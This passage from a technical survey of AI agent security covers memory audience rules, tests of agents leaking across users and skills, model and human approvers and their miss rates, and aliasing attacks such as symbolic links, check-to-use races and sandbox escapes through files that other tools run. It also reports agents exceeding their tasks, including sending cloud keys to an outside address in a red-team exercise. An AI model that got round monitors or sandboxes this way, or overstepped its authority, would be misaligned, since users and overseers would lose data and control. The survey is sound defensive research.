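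| People present now | Bank balance | Tax deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | recalled | recalled |
| Accountant and owner | recalled | recalled |
| Accountant and other client | withheld | recalled |
| All three | withheld | recalled |
| Unclear | withheld | withheld |

Liu proves four properties of the rule:

- No stored fact enters a conversation that includes someone outside its audience. This follows directly from the definition.
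- A smaller group can recall at least as much as a larger group that contains it. If V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂) and V(C₂) ⊆ Aud(m), then V(C₁) ⊆ Aud(m). The other client can therefore ask about the deadline in private.
- If the system cannot determine who is present, it assumes that everyone is and recalls only public facts.
- A planted fact gets the audience of the conversation it came from, whatever its text says, so it cannot spread to a wider one.

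In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the prompt and every permitted fact remained available. Liu acknowledges that the result holds by construction, because the rule compares two sets and no model is involved in the decision. The comparison system leaked in all 79 scenarios, but Liu had defined it to include the forbidden facts. The test is still a useful check on the code, since any route from memory to prompt that skipped the rule would break the guarantee. It doesn't measure how well the system resists attackers, and it assumes the chat service correctly reports who is present.

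Liu also looked at what a refusal reveals. In the part of memory that stores facts about people and organisations, a direct lookup returns the same "not found" reply whether an entry is missing or off limits, so the assistant can't tell from the reply that a protected entry exists.

The rule blocks some harmless recall. If the accountant tells each client privately that the office will close on Friday, the assistant stores two facts with two audiences. With both clients present, it can recall neither, even though both know about the closure. Liu accepts this limitation because the system would otherwise have to infer who already knows what, and a wrong inference would leak information. The system also withholds summaries about a person or organisation from everyone except the principal, because a summary may combine facts with different audiences.

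A planted fact can still mislead the people in its own audience, including the accountant. The rule also controls only what enters the prompt. When the accountant works alone, the assistant can recall both clients' secrets, and the rule would not stop it from emailing one client's balance to the other.

### Protections missing from existing agents

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and accept third-party extensions called skills. The agents were OpenClaw, the best known; IronClaw, designed for security; Nanobot, kept deliberately small; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. All four put the results of successive tools into one shared context, and none had a deliberate policy for isolating them.

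The researchers then tried to cross the boundaries between users and between skills:

| Attempt | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's data | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Change another user's data | succeeded | succeeded | failed | succeeded |
| List other users' accounts | succeeded | succeeded | failed | succeeded |
| Read another skill's data | succeeded | not applicable | succeeded | succeeded |
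| Overwrite the agent's memory from a skill | succeeded | not applicable | succeeded | succeeded |

An attempt counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The agents used an open-weight Qwen model, so the researchers repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. GPT-5.5 disclosed the other user's secret on OpenClaw, but on IronClaw it retrieved the secret and returned only a redacted version. Whether a user's data stayed private therefore depended on how the model behaved in a particular setting.

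OpenClaw's developers do not promise to protect its users from one another. In the documentation, they assume one trusted operator for each gateway, the component that receives messages for the agents. Operators can give teammates different roles, but the developers describe these as guardrails for collaboration and advise anyone who hosts several customers to run an isolated gateway for each. Separate installations then share nothing by default, but the operator has to set them up. Pirch and colleagues tested mostly default settings because ordinary users are likely to keep them, and argue that security should not depend on a user's expertise.

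### An agent and its own data

Separate workspaces prevent agents from interfering with each other or leaking each other's data, but they don't control what an agent does with its own data. The other client's assistant has legitimate reasons to hold the hostile invoice, that client's bank file and a working mailbox. Separation limits the loss to one client, but the assistant can still send the bank file to the attacker unless something controls what data leaves the workspace.

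It also offers little help when a task needs data from both clients. If the accountant asks for a comparison of the two clients' costs, some agent has to read both sets of accounts, and an instruction in either client's documents could lead it to reveal the other's figures. In Rushby's design, a component that handles several parties' data is one of the few that must be verified, and nobody can yet verify a language model.

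## The view that fixed rules need judgement beside them

Written policies, labels and separate workspaces require someone to decide beforehand what an agent may do. Some researchers argue that nobody can decide all of it in advance, because least privilege depends on the task, which is described in ordinary language and can change halfway through. On this view, a person or a model has to judge some requests while the agent works.

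### Permissions that depend on the task

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. The app's developer knows its purpose, so they can choose its permissions from a fixed list and show them to the user at installation. An analyst can check the code to see whether the app needs those permissions. An agent has no equivalent developer and no fixed code, because it works out new steps for each request.

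In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. Clearing the agent's context and deriving a new policy is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If it keeps its context, text from strangers may influence the new policy.

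An agent summarising issue 745 might discover that it depends on another issue and decide to cover both. The user would probably welcome this, even though text on a web page has changed what the agent does, as it does in a prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the two cases differ in where the text came from and how much it changes the task.

They also describe a "fuzzy" security boundary, a version of the semantic gap that KAIROS faces. A policy about a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes is brittle, but a policy about "commenting" gives the monitor no definite event to check. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce, using information from each website's developers.

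An agent can produce a bad outcome even when each of its permissions is correct. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but renewal commits the firm to a contract, which was not part of the task. OpenAI recommends task-scoped authority, meaning short-lived credentials for a particular task and resource, with independent approval for any new commitment. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported that agents did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions.

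### Approval by a person

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every write, shell command and network connection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew, an effect called approval fatigue. Adding a sandbox cut the prompts by 84%, because commands could run inside it without approval.

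Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went through automatically, in some cases because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

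Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

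| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. The further gain from reorganising that information could be chance, since only 20 people used each prompt. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a short session where half the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, unsafe requests are rare and fatigue is likely to matter more.

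People could instead decide once, by writing standing rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. People who approved every action themselves blocked 60% of the excessive ones. Those who reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them blocked 54%. A third group, who wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked only 40%.

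The rules did little because 81% of them were set to "ask", which postponed the decision. When an excessive action came up, the people who had written the rules approved it two-thirds of the time. In the group with a model reviewer, the model referred all seven excessive actions to people, who approved them 46% of the time. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller who never asked for $12 insurance may still want it. But the study suggests that a person's approval is weak evidence that an action belonged to the task.

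### Policies that a model writes for each task

Companies usually grant permissions by role, because nobody could reset an employee's access for every piece of work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions each task needs when someone assigns it. The agent then receives only the credentials for that task, and it cannot misuse one it never received, however capable it is.

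*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) introduced Conseca, which has an isolated model write the policy. Suppose Alice asks an agent to answer any urgent work emails. The model receives her request, the tool descriptions and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as a list of email addresses. It doesn't receive the emails. It might then write a policy that forbids deleting emails and allows sending them only from Alice's account, to addresses at her company and with "urgent" in the subject line. Each rule comes with a reason that a person can check. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, so a planted instruction can't override it.

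Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities. With no policy, the agent forwarded those messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails said.

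Conseca typically fails when a task depends on instructions in documents that its policy-writing model hasn't read. Like CaMeL's planner, the model can't anticipate those instructions, so it must either refuse the actions they call for or write a loose policy. Its policies also depend on how well it understands the user's preferences and ordinary social norms.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, control which source may fill each part of a request. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create an issue in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may contribute to the issue's text but never to the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository, a list of permitted tools would not catch the change, because creating an issue is allowed. Their system, IntentCap, works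 as follows:

1. Software labels each input as the user's intent, workflow instructions, a tool description or data from the running environment.
2. A model proposes a lease, which is a short-lived permission for one operation with specific arguments.
3. A deterministic checker verifies that every field came from the source entitled to fill it, and that the lease stays within what the user authorised.
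4. The agent acts, which uses up the lease. The permission to create an issue, for example, expires after one use.

Let A(U) be everything the user authorised, A(L) what a lease allows and A(L′) what the agent may pass on to a subtask. The checker requires

A(L′) ⊆ A(L) ⊆ A(U)

An IntentCap lease cannot exceed the user's original grant, so authority can only narrow, whereas Progent allows it to expand if someone approves. The IntentCap limit holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes leases, because that model cannot accept them.

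Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. When they merged the four sources into one trusted category, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, so most of the protection comes from keeping the sources separate. The test used recorded events, and the researchers have not yet tested attackers who adapt to the labelling or to the way the model writes leases.

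IntentCap is likely to refuse too much when the user's instructions are in a document. If the owner of the small firm pastes in an email and asks the assistant to write to the address inside it, the prototype cannot tell whose words the email contains, so it doesn't let that text determine the recipient. Control over fields also would not, by itself, keep bank balances out of a permitted letter.

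### A model that decides each request

A model can also judge each request as it arises, when more is known about the task. Claude Code's auto mode does this for shell commands and other risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer with its explanations, and instructions in a hostile document can't reach the reviewer directly.

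In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged what the user had approved. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends auto mode for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but not as a replacement for careful review of critical systems.

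Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Pincer*, object that such a reviewer doesn't learn what a particular user considers normal, and that it has the usual difficulty with scripts. Their system judges access to files instead. The working agent can see only file names at first. When it needs a file, it requests access from a second model, the digital twin, which acts for the user. If the twin approves, the operating system grants access until the task ends, whatever tool or script the agent uses to open the file.

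The twin learns from the user's past requests, the permissions they granted and the files that earlier tasks used. File names are a weak point because an attacker can choose them. An attacker could name a file in a shared project to suggest a corrected tax return, and the twin might release it when the user asks for a tax summary. Pincer therefore replaces each part of a file's path with a random-looking code. The twin can still detect that two files share a folder, but it can no longer use the meaning of their names.

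The twin then votes three times:

- v₁ uses the user's own requests and permissions, with past file use and the new request in coded form.
- v₂ also uses the file's contents and the agent's stated reason for wanting it.
- v₃ uses the same information as v₁, plus a policy that the twin drafted when the task began.

Pincer grants access only if all three votes, v₁, v₂ and v₃, are in favour. A hostile file might cause v₂ to be in favour, but Pincer will still deny access if v₁ is against. Rathee and colleagues call this property grant integrity. It follows from requiring every vote to pass, but it doesn't guarantee that v₁ is correct.

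They tested Pincer on synthetic histories of two users, a software developer and a litigator, with 138 attacks and 161 ordinary requests. The table covers the cases in which the working agent actually asked for the file in question:

| Who decides | Developer: forbidden requests granted (%) | Developer: legitimate requests granted (%) | Litigator: forbidden requests granted (%) | Litigator: legitimate requests granted (%) |
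|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with general safety instructions | 48.9 | 98.1 | 30.9 | 93.7 |
| Model with the user's history and unprotected notes | 61.9 | 98.1 | 32.6 | 96.2 |
| Conseca, adapted to files | 63.5 | 91.3 | 16.0 | 98.1 |
| Pincer | 28.4 | 89.7 | 8.1 | 90.9 |

Pincer granted far fewer forbidden requests than the alternatives, but it still granted more than a quarter of them for the developer. It also refused about a tenth of legitimate requests. The two users' agents ran on different models, so the difference in their results may come from the models rather than the users' work. The alternatives used two to five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and Pincer used two or three times as many as the alternatives, although Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce its token use.

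A twin can also learn unsafe habits from its user. Rathee and colleagues assume that the user makes safe decisions, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A twin trained on those approvals could reproduce the carelessness it was meant to replace. Even a careful twin would grant the invoice assistant access to the bank file, because the assistant needs it. The prototype controls access to files but not emails, so another check would have to stop the leak.

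### The remaining one per cent

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows the other 1%. That rate is an average over test requests, and an attacker can search for requests that the monitor wrongly allows. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% after 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but repeated attempts can still raise the chance of success. Anthropic reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Those figures measure an agent's own resistance, but a model that reviews the agent's requests may have similar weaknesses.

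Designers can protect a judge by hiding untrusted text from it, but the judge may then lack information it needs. For example, auto mode's reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or invented it. In the Pincer tests, the judge that kept unprotected notes had more information than the one with only general instructions, but it also granted more forbidden requests. The KAIROS oracle reads untrusted text, and some attacks exploited this.

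A judge that relies only on the user's words can also fail if someone has deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine steps, asked it to send cloud login keys to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer comparing the action with the request would have found that they matched.

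### Judgement within fixed limits

The usual reply is that a judge need not be perfect if a deterministic layer limits what it can allow. Suppose fixed rules permit the set of actions F and the judge approves the set J. The agent may then perform only the actions in

F ∩ J

An attacker who fully controls the judge can make J as large as they like, but the agent still cannot leave F. Anthropic concludes from the exercise that only limits on network and file access would have protected the keys. OpenAI likewise advises that a reviewing model should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

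In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority its task required, which reduced excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. They present this training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not a substitute for them.

Hossain and colleagues propose that software should block clear violations and people should decide the cases where evidence is missing. Their monitor tracks which data went into each file. When it blocked both violations and unclear cases, the number of attacked runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 52 of 120 to 6. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100.

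The reply is weaker when F has to be large. For the invoice assistant, fixed rules could limit email to the accountant and known suppliers and forbid attachments. A judge would then decide whether each email to a supplier contains only what that supplier should learn. If the judge is wrong, a supplier may receive the bank data, but a stranger can't. An owner who could not accept even that risk would have to forbid emails to suppliers or read every one.

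### Evidence on how much to delegate

Existing tests don't establish how much judgement is safe to delegate. Auto mode was tested on only 52 real cases, so its true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. IntentCap had no unsafe acceptances in 3,746 events, which would put its error rate below about 0.1% if the events were independent and representative. But attackers have no reason to use attacks like those in the benchmark. Tests would be more convincing if the attackers knew the design, could retry, and tried to corrupt the judge's inputs as well as the agent.

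Human reviewers also need testing, and Hossain and colleagues suggest varying how often violations occur and showing reviewers deliberately wrong summaries to see whether they notice. A fair comparison would give people and models the same requests, with violations as rare as they are in ordinary work.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether agents can be trusted to limit their own privileges. It would compare agents given no guidance, an instruction to prefer low privilege, a visible cost for each privilege, or a visible cost with an enforced budget. If visible costs alone reduced excessive privilege, steering agents would take little effort. If only the enforced budget reduced it, designers would have to rely on enforcement.

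Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on how much damage a single error can do. OpenAI suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. For an assistant that drafts letters for the owner to send, that outcome is a bad draft, and a judge that misses one case in a hundred may be good enough. The same judge is much harder to accept if the assistant itself can send the bank file.

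## Do rules written on names hold for the objects behind them?

Most access rules refer to names. If the owner of the small firm forbids the assistant to read the payroll file, a simple monitor compares the file name in each request with the forbidden one. But the operating system uses the name to find an object, here the file on disk, and the same object can have other names. Aliasing occurs when two or more names or references lead to the same object.

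A rule written on a name can fail to hold for the object behind it in two ways. A file, program or network address can have several names, so a rule about one name misses the others. Two parties can also hold references to the same object, and either may change it, so an object that passed a check may be different by the time the agent uses it.

### Second names and late changes

Suppose the assistant can reach the folder with the payroll file, and one of the "invoices" is a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, here the payroll file. When the assistant asks to open that invoice, the monitor finds no rule against the name, and the operating system returns the payroll data. A hard link, which gives a file a second name that works just like the first, would have the same result. So would writing the payroll file's name with different capitalization on a computer that ignores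 case.

Let r(n, t) be the object that name n leads to at time t. A list N of forbidden names protects object o only if it includes every name for it:

if r(n, t) = o, then n ∈ N

An agent that can create links can keep adding names for a forbidden object, so no fixed list of forbidden names stays complete for long. A list of permitted names has a similar weakness, because someone can point a permitted name at a forbidden object.

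The monitor could follow each link before it decides, but the answer may not last. If the monitor checks the name at time t₁ and the operating system opens the file at time t₂, the check is valid only if

r(n, t₁) = r(n, t₂)

and nobody has changed the object's contents in a way that matters. This is the gap between time of check and time of use. Agents widen it, because the model has to process one result before it makes the next tool call.

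Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, such as a calendar entry, which could have changed in the gap between the two calls. They combined three defences: rewriting the user's request, watching for risky pairs of calls, and fusing such pairs into a single tool. Together these cut the share of runs with such a gap from 12% to 8%. Fusing shortened the average delay in one group of tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, which leaves an attacker much less time but doesn't remove the gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work that found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

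### Five gaps between name and object

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many attacks on coding agents have one cause: a check approves a name, and a later step turns that name into a different object. This happens in five places:

| What the check covers | What takes effect | How they can differ |
|---|---|---|
| A file path | The file that the system opens | Links, letter case, or a directory that someone swaps after the check |
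| A command and its arguments | What the program does | Options that make a reading command write files or run code |
| Files in a code repository | Code that git, the version-control program, runs | Repository settings that tell git to start other programs |
| A path in the workspace | A program that another tool runs later | Tools that recognise a file by its contents or by convention |
| The text of an approval | The request that finally runs | Reuse, changed arguments or a changed object |

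Path checks and approval prompts can fail together. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, from July 2026, describes six coding assistants that followed a link inside a project and wrote to a file elsewhere on the user's machine. Some showed an approval prompt first, but it gave only the link's name, in some cases even though the model's reasoning had identified the real target. Two assistants wrote the file and then offered to undo it, and one never requested approval.

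Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the problem. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It later said it had added a warning about links shortly before the report arrived. Wiz counters that consent requires accurate information. That seems right, since a user who approves an edit to a settings file has not agreed to an edit of their login keys.

Files that other tools run later are the hardest to control from inside a sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the limits of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it, so the sandbox itself stayed intact. Code editors, for example, run tasks that a project's settings define, so those settings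 are in effect programs. The vendors fixed five of the seven problems, and Google downgraded its two as difficult to exploit. The researchers' employer, Pillar Security, sells a product for this problem, but the vendors' fixes support most of the findings.

### Zero-Trust Agent Cells

Commey's own design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), treats the agent as fully compromised. The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox in which it can't read the contents of workspace files, use the network or start programs. Its only way to do any of these things is to send a request to a broker, which handles it in six stages:

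1. Authenticate. The broker verifies the cell's signature and refuses a request it has already received.
2. Resolve. It follows the name as the operating system would and identifies the object. For a file, that means the real path and the inode number, which the operating system uses to identify the file itself.
3. Decide. It applies the policy to that object, and allows the request, denies it or marks it for review.
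4. Gate. If the request needs review, it waits for a person to approve it.
5. Execute. It walks to the file one directory at a time, refusing any link on the way. For a read, it then compares the file's inode number with the one it authorised, and stops if they differ.
6. Record. It signs a log entry for the result, having already logged the authorisation before it acted.

Even after this work, the broker can't easily find the other names of a file with several hard links, so reading such a file directly requires approval. For web requests, the broker interprets the address once, sends the request to exactly that destination, and checks the policy again if the server redirects it.

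The broker also has to confine the programs it starts, such as a Python script. It translates its path rules into a sandbox for each program, which blocks network access and prevents the program from starting others. This stops any leftover process from swapping a file while the broker handles a later request.

An approval covers one use of one object. The reviewer's screen shows the resolved operation, so a request to read a harmless-looking link appears as a request to read the file behind it. The broker then ties the approval to

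(cell, tool, arguments, object)

For a git commit, which saves a set of changes, it also includes the main parts of the repository's state. When the agent presents the approval, the broker resolves the request again and refuses it if any of these has changed. The approval expires after ten minutes or on first use. This prevents an agent from getting approval for a test file and then pointing the same name at a password file.

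### The 74 attacks

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, including recreations of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. An attack counted as successful if it had a real effect, such as changing a file or sending a planted secret to a server. With no defence, every attack succeeded. One comparison system was a tool allowlist that checked paths as text and limited commands and hosts. Another added a sandbox around commands, similar to the sandboxes in deployed agents.

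| Category | Attacks | Succeeded against the allowlist | Succeeded against the allowlist with sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held by ZTAC for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files for other tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
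| Acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC disguised a secret in traffic to a permitted address, which is an egress problem, not an aliasing one. Of the 10 disclosed incidents, the allowlist stopped none, the version with a sandbox stopped four, and ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

The totals overstate the role of aliasing. The simpler systems have no defence against the 21 attacks in the last three categories. Of the other 53 attacks, the allowlist failed to stop 45 and the version with a sandbox failed to stop 35. Some of these failures were also ordinary gaps in the policy. The eight attacks that planted files for other tools are the clearest result, because adding the sandbox stopped none of them.

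The 14 attacks that ZTAC held for approval did no harm because nobody approved them in the test. A real reviewer would probably approve some, as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did. When Commey removed the approval stage, 18 more attacks succeeded, more than when any other single part of the broker was removed. Five more succeeded when the broker based its decisions on requested names instead of resolved ones. Without the cell's sandbox, all ten attacks that avoided the broker succeeded, as expected from Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

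ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations, with 8 approval prompts, and 4 of 7 longer workflows. The simpler systems completed all of them. Most of ZTAC's failures came from measures that close aliasing gaps. Under ZTAC, a program can't start another program, which many software builds need to do. A commit can't include edited files directly from the workspace, because the agent could change them after the review. A request that does no work took 4.0 milliseconds, and ZTAC added 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to the running time of the programs Commey measured.

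These figures come from one small Python project on macOS, with scripts in place of a working agent. They show that the broker enforces its rules under pressure, but give little evidence of how often ordinary work would fail.

### Eight flaws in the prototype

While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself and fixed them before the final test:

| Flaw | Fix |
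|---|---|
| An approval covered the requested name, so the agent could point that name at another file afterwards. | The approval covers the resolved file. |
| An approved commit could include changes that the agent added after the review. | The approval covers the repository's state. |
| A leftover process could swap a directory for a link between the check and the read. | The broker checks each directory on the path, and programs can't start other programs. |
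| A script could write a file in an ordinary directory and then give that directory a protected name. | The sandbox protects the directory's name as well as its contents. |
| A new file could avoid a rule by using different letter case. | Rules ignore case. |
| A setting meant to stop git from calling outside programs broke its ordinary display of changes. | The broker uses a different setting. |
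| A file's name could act as a rule when the broker copied it into a sandbox's rules. | The broker converts such names to plain text. |
| A program could read a protected file through a hard link, although the broker would have held the same read for review. | The broker starts no program while any file in the workspace has a second hard link. |

All except the broken display of changes were gaps between a name and the object behind it, in a system built to close such gaps. Each was in a step that the design treated as internal, and Commey reports that extending the attacks kept exposing new aliases. Overlapping defences helped against the directory swap. In ten trials of each setup, it never worked when at least one of its two fixes was active, and always worked when neither was.

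The rules about files for other tools cover only the tools that Commey knew of. Even a complete list would not cover a build script or test that the agent edits as part of its job and the developer later runs. The broker's guarantee also excludes changes that the developer's own editor makes to a file while the broker is handling a request.

### Approvals that miss what a request leads to

An approved request can run exactly as written and still do more than the user expected. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one exact commit command in a project where a script automatically added every edited file to each commit, which is a common setup. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included a file that the approved command did not mention. No attacker was involved, and no text steered the agent.

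Wang writes E(c, σ) for the effects of a tool call c on a machine in state σ, where σ includes any automatic scripts. Wang's defence is a token tied to the agent, session, tool and arguments, so it can verify c but not σ. The token stopped a subagent from using the main agent's approval, but it blocked only one of the nine commits. The agent had added another command to that one, while the other eight calls matched the approval exactly. ZTAC avoids this problem by switching off automatic scripts whenever it runs git.

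A file can also stay the same while the files it depends on change. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied files that people approve before software is deployed. Such a file may contain only an instruction to apply a configuration, while other files set the software's permissions. In the histories of 20 public repositories, 542 commits changed a file that the approved run would read, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. Three repositories account for 203 of the 296, so the rate elsewhere may differ considerably.

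Hossen therefore proposes approving a set of files. If A is the set of files that a run is configured to read and S is the set that the approval covers, the approval is sound when

A ⊆ S

In these histories, a standing approval of exactly the files in A would have needed renewing after about one commit in ten. Approving a snapshot of the whole repository is simpler, but the next commit ends that approval.

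The difficulty is listing all the relevant files. A. Hossen asked Codex CLI and Claude Code to record the files behind four tasks, and 59 of 62 records covered all the relevant files present. But for one task, 16 runs produced five different sets of files, and two of those runs left out every file that defined the cloud resources. Hossen concludes that the monitor should treat the agent's list as a suggestion and check it against more reliable evidence, such as the inputs that the deployment tool itself reports.

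### The limits of checking commands

A monitor can avoid some of these problems by judging a structured description of an action instead of the text of a command. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate that receives the operation and its resolved targets. When the command gives a program's path, the gate also receives a digest, a short fingerprint of the program's contents. The gate decides mainly by whether a target is actually in a protected or unprotected zone.

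The gate decided all 61 fixed test cases correctly. To check the tests themselves, Jing then introduced 50 deliberate errors into the gate, one at a time, and the tests detected 46. One of the undetected errors made the gate ignore symbolic links when it resolved the objects that a request had declared. No test declared a path containing a link, so a gate with this aliasing flaw could still pass every test.

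Jing also ran 65 test scripts, of which 8 were harmless. Without the gate, 25 scripts had effects that the policy forbade. With it, none did, and all the harmless scripts still ran. AppArmor, an access-control system built into Linux, left 8 of the 25 effects when Jing gave it the same policy. Some of what the gate can't determine would matter for any agent:

- It judges the steps of a command separately, so a value set in one step doesn't inform its judgement of the next.
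- It can recognise a renamed copy of a program from its digest, but someone has to maintain a list of known programs for that to affect the decision.
- It covers only effects on files, so an action with no file target may still do harm over the network.

Resolving a name to the object behind it can also lose information that matters for access control. Jing adapted 216 cases from an earlier Windows study, and the gate allowed 30 actions that should have been refused according to the original cases. Mistakes in adapting the cases explain 20 of these. The other 10 arose because the original rules protected particular names, while the gate protected zones. A file inside the workspace can be dangerous because of its name if another tool looks for files with that name and runs them. ZTAC handles this by resolving the path and then applying rules about names to the resolved path.

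### When the rule depends on the reader

Identifying the right file isn't enough if the policy depends on which program opens it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a research group whose coding agent edits and builds a physics simulation. The compiler, which turns the source code into a working program, has to read files containing unpublished models that the agent must not read. But the agent starts the compiler, and both run as the same user.

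Roy listed 15 routes by which the protected files' contents could reach the agent and compared the mechanisms that could block them. Claude Code's permission rules and its command sandbox covered the same 2 routes. The sandbox alone covered another 7, most of which opened the file indirectly, such as through a link or another path to the same program. The permission rules alone covered the agent's built-in file reader. Neither covered the remaining 5, each of which used something the rules had to permit, such as the repository's history or the compiler in a mode that prints its input. The container around the agent blocked none, because the protected files were inside the project. Roy tried only 2 routes and classified most from documentation and reasoning, so the comparison shows which routes each mechanism can be configured to block rather than how often an attack would work.

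The group's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, although it protected only two paths. The last revision corrected the rules for 15 commands that the list had blocked for a directory but not for a single file, and it added no new command names. The rules also blocked harmless work. Over seven weeks, 54 of 64 refusals rejected a whole chain of commands because of one part.

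A broker could build the program under a separate account and return only the result. But compiler error messages quote lines of source code, so passing them on would give the agent some of the protected text. Without them, the agent can't correct its mistakes.

### Which designs survive aliasing

Private workspaces need the least change. A second name is useless if the object isn't there, as long as links can't lead outside.

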